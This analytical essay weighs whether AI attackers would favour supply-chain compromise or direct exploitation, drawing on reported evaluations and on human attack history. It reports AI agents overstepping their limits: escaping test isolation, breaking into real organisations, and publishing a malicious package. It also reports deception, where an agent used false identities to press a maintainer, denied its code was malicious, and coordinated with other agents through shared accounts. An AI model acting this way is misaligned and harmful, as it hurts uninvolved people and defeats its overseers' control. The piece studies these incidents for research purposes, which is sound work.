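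The SolarWinds intruders may have entered so few of the networks they had infected because they were short of staff. If so, AI could now let them work inside many more. Anthropic linked another operator in the report to Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29, the group behind SolarWinds. That operator used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it when they had. The Next Web doesn't say how the operator got into its targets' networks.

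### Agents that broke in directly

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on systems that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to get online, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An internal research model of about the same scale as the released model GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

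The test was ExploitGym, the same set of known flaws that Anthropic used to measure its models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later commissioned an analysis from two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, which focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal answers. On either account, they attacked Hugging Face for information it held about their task.

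Hugging Face supplies files to many developers, so a criminal who got in might have tampered with those files. The agents' task gave them a reason to read files there, but no reason to alter anything for other users. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Human spies have also broken into suppliers just for the suppliers' data.

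The incident also doesn't show what OpenAI's models would do in ordinary use. OpenAI concludes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. But CyberScoop reports in *OpenAI* that the behaviour had already emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier.

OpenAI (2026) describes a simpler case at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. The models had to find hidden information in a simulated system and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The target's made-up name matched a real domain, so a model exploited a basic flaw in the website there and then used credentials it found to operate the site. As far as the model could tell, it was attacking its assigned target by the method the exercise called for.

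In late September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

### Agents that tried the supplier route

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during security evaluations. A misconfiguration had left a third-party testing environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that one of the models, Mythos 5, a successor to Claude Mythos Preview, had put a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems.

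The package is the only known case here in which an agent's own code reached outsiders through a public registry. It may not be a supply-chain compromise in the narrow sense, because ENISA's definition would exclude it if Mythos 5 published a new package without changing anyone else's.

A few days earlier, an agent had tried to tamper with an existing project. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking activity, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

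Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates overstate the evidence because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The GPT-5.6 Sol run also depended on another developer's agent, which had left a GitHub token in public that the model reused, according to OpenAI.

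The most serious actions came from a Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, when another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new variant, claiming to have corrected a mistake. The maintainer refused the code.

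The XZ Utils operation used similar pressure but took more than two years, whereas the Mythos 5 agent had at most four days. AISI found that no harm resulted, but warns that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which explains that the agent chose a supply-chain attack as a way to solve the exercise. Its target was therefore the simulated network, and the open-source project was a way to reach it. That could work only if a machine in the network installed the project's code from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been looking for a similar opening when it checked whether a machine in the network was polling GitHub or another update service. If no machine was, the supply-chain attack could not have worked, and the agent's choice shows only what it had inferred about its options.

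AISI's mistakes also pushed the agents towards unusual methods. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, or that they shouldn't deceive people. But the prompts don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the information they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

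It isn't clear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. In reasoning that AISI published, the agent concluded that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

### How often GPT-6 Astra did the same in simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, AISI tested whether the model would repeat this behaviour (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached the real internet. Astra's instructions were only to complete a security evaluation, and its cyber classifiers were off.

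According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts and then proposed an attack on targets outside the exercise. It picked a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. To win the reviewer's trust, it submitted harmless contributions and posted supportive comments under false identities.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI recorded none for GPT-5.5 but used a smaller set of tests for that model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The percentages would fit 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and three in 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and the difference between the models would probably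 be real, though its size would be uncertain.

A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it. GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried less often, or tried and failed. Success also depended on a language model playing the reviewer, which may have been easier to fool than the maintainer who turned Mythos 5 away.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Astra also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks, so the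 attack rate partly depends on the automated reply.

The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. Such signs could make a model more likely to attack if it treats the people involved as fictional, or lead it to behave better if it treats the situation as a test.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be right, because how often a model exceeds its scope depends on the exercise. AISI built its scenarios around incidents that had already happened, after tasks on which earlier attempts had failed. Astra may stay within its limits on most tasks but break them in the situation AISI recreated.

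### A network with no supplier to attack

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, covers a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, where the designers had not planted any route to compromise. The models, again with their safeguards off, had to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of a fictional company.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents tested ideas about how the defences worked and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

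All of these attacks were direct, but AISI's tests allowed no alternative. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every test with the internet off, so the models could not reach an outside supplier. A configuration mistake also let them reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of how they would get in from outside. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks.

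### Choices that the tests made for the agents

The table sets out what each case allowed. A dash means that the accounts cited here don't settle the point.

| Case | Setting | Safeguards | Routes open | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Espionage run by people | On, but the operators manipulated the model | Targets' own systems, others unknown | Direct exploitation and stolen credentials |
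| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's internal test | Reduced | Internet, after the agents broke isolation | Direct break-in |
| Irregular, 2026 | Outside test of OpenAI's models | Reduced | Internet, by mistake | Direct exploitation |
| Anthropic's disclosure, 2026 | Anthropic's security tests | – | Internet, by mistake | Break-ins at three organisations and a PyPI package |
| AISI's 122 runs, 2026 | Simulated networks | Classifiers off | Simulated networks and the real internet | Attempted supply-chain compromise in the most serious case |
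| AISI's Astra simulations, 2026 | Entirely simulated | Classifiers off | Simulated systems and simulated internet | Supply-chain compromise in 29.2% of Astra's runs |
| Zero Energy, 2026 | Simulated network | Off | The network only | Direct attack |

Agents attacked suppliers only where they could reach the internet or a simulation of it. The 29.2% figure is the share of runs in which a particular kind of misbehaviour occurred, in a test built to look for it. It does not measure how often Astra chose a supplier over a direct break-in. The other 70.8% of runs were not necessarily direct attacks, and could include runs in which Astra stopped, stayed within scope or failed halfway through a supplier attack.

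The comparisons between models are more informative because AISI gave the models similar tasks under the same conditions. Astra attacked suppliers more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulations, and Mythos 5 overstepped its limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the 122 runs. The test design can't fully account for those gaps, so the models themselves must differ. They could differ in persistence, skill at deceiving people or tendency to respect limits, none of which is a preference for attacking suppliers.

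The two Mythos 5 cases come closest to a pattern, since in separate tests the model published a malicious package and tried to plant code in somebody else's project. But agents in both tests had a difficult task and unplanned or loosely supervised internet access, and open-source software is among the few things online that strangers can publish or offer to change without breaking in. A fairer test of preference would give an agent working direct and supplier routes to the same target, tell it about both, and vary how hard each one was.

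## How far human attackers' choices predict an AI attacker's

AI agents have taken whichever routes their testers left open, so a forecaster has to rely on the much longer record of human attackers. The argument for doing so is that human attackers choose a route based on cost, reach, risk and goal, and that an AI attacker, facing similar options, would choose similarly.

Even if both premises are true, two attackers with the same options will choose alike only if they want similar things and accept similar risks. Those similarities are likely when people direct the AI, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, because the operators still have their own aims, employers and fear of arrest. Many more such operators could soon have capable models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to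 seven months earlier. The human record is weaker evidence about an agent that targets real projects without being asked to, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests.

### Reasons, habits and luck

Some human attackers clearly chose a route that suited their aims. The ASUS intruders did so when they had only hardware addresses to identify their targets, and credential thieves did so when they went after developers' machines.

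Habit and luck also seem to have influenced attackers' choices. APT41 spent years inside game companies, and TeamPCP may have got into Trivy by accident. Mandiant's investigators saw exploitation of public-facing systems 19 times as often as software supply-chain compromise, but nobody knows how much of that gap comes from reasons that would apply to any attacker and how much from what human crews already knew how to do.

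AI models may have their own leanings when choosing attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. Because the models faced the same situation, cost and reach can't explain the gap. These replays are better evidence of an attacker's own leanings than anything in the human record, because nobody can rerun an attack like SolarWinds with a different intelligence service. They don't show how often Mythos 5 would pick a supplier at the start of a task, because each replay began with the earlier steps already fixed.

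The replays are also more reliable for comparing models than the original incident. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI's report doesn't establish that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran under matching conditions.

### What an AI attacker could choose from

Human and AI attackers face the same suppliers, products and package registries, and much of an attack's reach comes from how many organisations use a product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats SolarWinds and MOVEit as two archetypes of supply-chain entry, and estimates that the MOVEit thefts exposed the data of about 90 million people. Either kind of reach would also be available to an AI attacker.

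But attackers' options are changing quickly, partly because of AI. Verizon says that attackers using AI have cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, and that its 2025 data predate the latest models. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in an Ivanti security product within 24 hours of the release of code demonstrating it. In June 2026 CISA gave American federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, citing AI as one reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in December, advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

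Organisations that manage this will be harder to enter directly, but many can't and will be easier. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on the latter, which it calls trailing-edge organisations, and argues that AI lowers the cost of each additional attack because an attacker can hand control to it mid-attack. An attacker willing to breach any organisation would find more targets it could enter directly, while one that wants to breach a well-run ministry might find fewer.

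The supplier route is changing too. Sophos warns that coding agents may install a malicious package before a registry can remove it. Figures from 2025 or earlier therefore describe a somewhat different choice from the one attackers face now.

### Patience, and the capacity to use every victim

Compromising a supplier has often taken skilled people months, which may be one reason few groups do it. Waiting is much less of a burden for an AI agent. The Hacker News reports that the Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code into an open-source project. But its plan rested on a false premise, because neither the project nor its maintainers had anything to do with the test. The case is evidence that an agent can persist, but not that it can choose targets well. No published case shows an agent keeping up a false identity for even a month.

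AI might also let an attacker work inside far more of the networks it infects. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers used to rely on generic methods such as ransomware because customising an attack for each victim cost too much. An agent could study each network and look for what is most valuable there. If a shortage of staff limits human spies, their past attacks understate what an AI attacker would gain from compromising a supplier. If fear of discovery is the main limit, extra capacity wouldn't help much.

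An AI attacker that wants broad access and has no particular targets in mind would have more in common with the people who wrote the npm worms than with spies such as APT29, so the spies' record is the wrong basis for predicting its choices. The closest human precedents are the worms, which were supply-chain compromises, and the mass exploitation of cPanel, which was direct exploitation.

### Speed and shared failure

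Other differences could lead an AI attacker to compromise suppliers less often than human attackers do. Exploits are getting easier to develop, and registries now remove some malicious packages within minutes. An attacker that can steal what it wants in hours also benefits less from a tampered update that can stay hidden for months. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that intruders will need substantially less time inside a network.

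Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, suggest how direct exploitation could reach as many victims as compromising a supplier. Human attackers look for one difficult bug in a product with millions of users, whereas language models could find thousands of easy bugs in products with thousands of users. A thousand bugs in products with a thousand users each would reach as many people as one bug in a product with a million users, and fixing one of the thousand bugs would reduce that reach by only a thousandth.

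Copies of one model may also choose the same methods, so a defender who recognises one can recognise the others, a risk that separate human groups don't share. On 28 July, one alert about data leaving through the Tor anonymity network led AISI to terminate every run of its evaluation within an hour. AISI owned the machines, so an attacker using separate servers would not be shut down so completely, but the agents had also made themselves easier to link to one another by reusing each other's GitHub accounts.

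Suppose an AI attacker approaches 20 open-source projects at once, with a 5% chance of success at each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each attempt also has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that ends all of them, the chance of at least one success and no alarm falls to 8% (0.90²⁰ − 0.85²⁰). The attacker would then do best with about eight attempts, but would still succeed only 16% of the time. Whether parallel attempts favour the supplier route depends on how well the attacker can keep them separate and whether maintainers warn one another.

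### Pay, careers, prison and orders

Human attackers have to pay people or be paid themselves. In May 2026 Sophos found an intruder it calls STAC6994 using about a dozen AI agents to develop malware and test it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and cut weeks of work to days. The intruder later deployed ransomware. Sophos also reports that some members of criminal forums worry AI will take their malware-writing work. Cheaper labour helps with both supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation, but most where labour is the largest cost, as it probably was in the SolarWinds operation.

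A team that has spent ten years writing exploits will probably keep writing them, and its managers have little reason to retrain it to infiltrate software companies. A single AI model can have both sets of skills, so an AI attacker could switch between the two methods more easily as prices change. It would still have tendencies from its training, as the replays of Mythos 5 suggest.

Human attackers, including the men charged over TeamPCP and APT41, can be arrested and prosecuted. An AI agent can't go to prison, though the people who run it can. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes a related test by AISI. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its progress and repeatedly edited it to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that attacking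 would be harmful and then attacked anyway. Learning that the target was an uninvolved person would stop many employees, but knowing that an act is harmful isn't the same as facing a penalty for it.

Intelligence officers also follow orders, which probably explains much of their selectivity. An AI working for an intelligence service would receive the same orders. An agent without such orders would pursue whatever goal its task and training had given it, and we can learn little about such goals from the known incidents because nearly all began with an instruction to attack something. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, and Claude had been told it was in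 a simulation.

### Changing one assumption at a time

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds each scenario from a type of attacker, a target and a sequence of events leading to harm. It then considers whether AI would raise the chance of success, the number of attacks or the strength of the defences an attacker could overcome. The same approach works for an attacker's choice of route. The table starts from the spy agency in the earlier cost model and changes one assumption in each row. The inputs are invented, so the direction of each change matters more than the dollar figures.

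| Assumption changed | Tampered update, cost per wanted victim | Zero-day, cost per wanted victim | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $57,000 | $40,000 | Zero-day |
| The zero-day costs $20,000, not $300,000 | $57,000 | $29,000 | Zero-day |
| Holding costs fall by 90% on both routes | $31,000 | $33,000 | Update, narrowly |
| The attacker wants 20% of victims, not 1% | $2,900 | $2,000 | Zero-day |
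| The update reaches 20,000 organisations, not 10,000 | $29,000 | $40,000 | Update |
| The chance of using the zero-day unnoticed falls from 50% to 35% | $57,000 | $66,000 | Update |
| The update's chance of staying hidden falls from 70% to 50% | $100,000 | $40,000 | Zero-day |
| Exposure of the update costs $1 million, not $5 million | $40,000 | $40,000 | Neither |
| Each month of delay costs $100,000 (14 months for the update, one for the zero-day) | $77,000 | $44,000 | Zero-day |

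An AI attacker's ability to use every victim reduces the resources needed for each victim used by the same factor in supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation, so it doesn't change which route is more efficient. This ability is a common reason for expecting AI to favour suppliers, but it favours them only if the attacker needs more victims than one exploit can provide and can't easily get another exploit.

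Patience changes the order of the routes only if it cuts holding costs by more than about 83%. The exposure row covers the penalties that people and governments fear. The update and the zero-day cost the same when being caught costs $1 million on either route, so the whole gap in the starting case comes from the extra political damage of a supplier compromise. If being caught cost nothing on either route, the zero-day would again be cheaper, at $20,000 against about $36,000 for the update.

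In the model, an exploit that reached 1,000 organisations instead of 5,000, with nothing else changed, would cost $200,000 per wanted victim. Using many small bugs would therefore be worthwhile only if the labour and risk of each exploit fell along with the price of the bug.

For the credential thief, the stolen publishing key cost $14 per useful victim and the n-day cost $80. The two would cost the same only if registries detected malicious packages fast enough to cut the chance of staying hidden until use from 50% to about 10%. An AI credential thief would therefore probably keep using packages for some time, unless registries got much better at catching them before anyone installed them.

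### What agencies and researchers expect

The most common published view is that AI mainly speeds up familiar techniques. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would enhance existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It expected AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development to be the most significant development, and was almost certain that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. This is close to a forecast that direct exploitation will grow.

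The NCSC also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. The two Astra models' success on AISI's Zero Energy network makes that part of the forecast look weaker. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

Sophos reached a similar conclusion a year later from its own investigations, finding faster attacks but only limited evidence of new types of attack. Guru and colleagues fit all 13,873 of their observations into existing MITRE ATT&CK categories, which is less surprising given that they set out to map behaviour onto those categories. They found that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, and that it stood out because an AI agent linked the techniques with little human help.

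Even if all of this is right, it doesn't settle which route an AI attacker would take. AI may not speed up supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation equally. If it cuts the effort of developing exploits tenfold and the effort of infiltrating a supplier by half, attackers will shift towards exploits, even without new techniques. If it mostly replaces patient human labour, they may shift towards supply-chain compromise.

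Carlini and Nasr's 2025 paper and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* expect a larger change, in which attackers can hit many victims and still tailor the attack to each. The latter, from February 2026, doubted that agents would routinely discover zero-days, but Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview two months later make that doubt harder to maintain. Both papers are mostly about what attackers do when exploits and labour are cheap, so they support expecting more supply-chain compromise and more direct exploitation, but not a particular balance between them.

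Commenting on the agents' supplier attacks, Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and disabled safeguards attacked real targets. Those conditions explain why an attack was possible, but not why Mythos 5 began one so much more often than three other models in Anthropic's replays. AISI attributes part of the behaviour to the model's persistence.

### Evidence that would separate the views

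If AI only makes existing attackers faster, incident-response firms should find intruders moving more quickly, while each initial access vector's share of intrusions stays about the same. If its main effect is to make exploits easier to develop, exploitation should account for a larger share, and more of the exploited flaws should be in products with few users. If attackers increasingly use AI to run slow, patient supplier attacks, investigators should find linked false identities contributing to many projects over months. If a larger proportion of infected organisations receive a second stage, that would suggest that staffing had limited how many victims attackers could follow up.

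These signs will be hard to interpret. According to Sophos, AI assistance usually leaves no trace in the data that security products collect. Sophos could describe STAC6994 in detail only because the operator had left the development system on a machine its analysts could examine. Slower patching could also increase exploitation, and criminals reusing the published Shai-Hulud code could increase supplier attacks.

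Controlled tests could show more clearly whether human attackers' choices predict an AI attacker's. Mathur reports that AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with separate starting positions outside and inside the network. Testers could add a simulated supplier whose software the network installs, so that the agent can choose between attacking directly and going through the supplier, and then vary the effort each route takes. If the model switches routes when the effort changes, it is responding to the same reasons as a human attacker who weighs effort, and the human record is some guide to its choices. If it chooses the supplier regardless of effort, its own behaviour in earlier runs would be a better guide.
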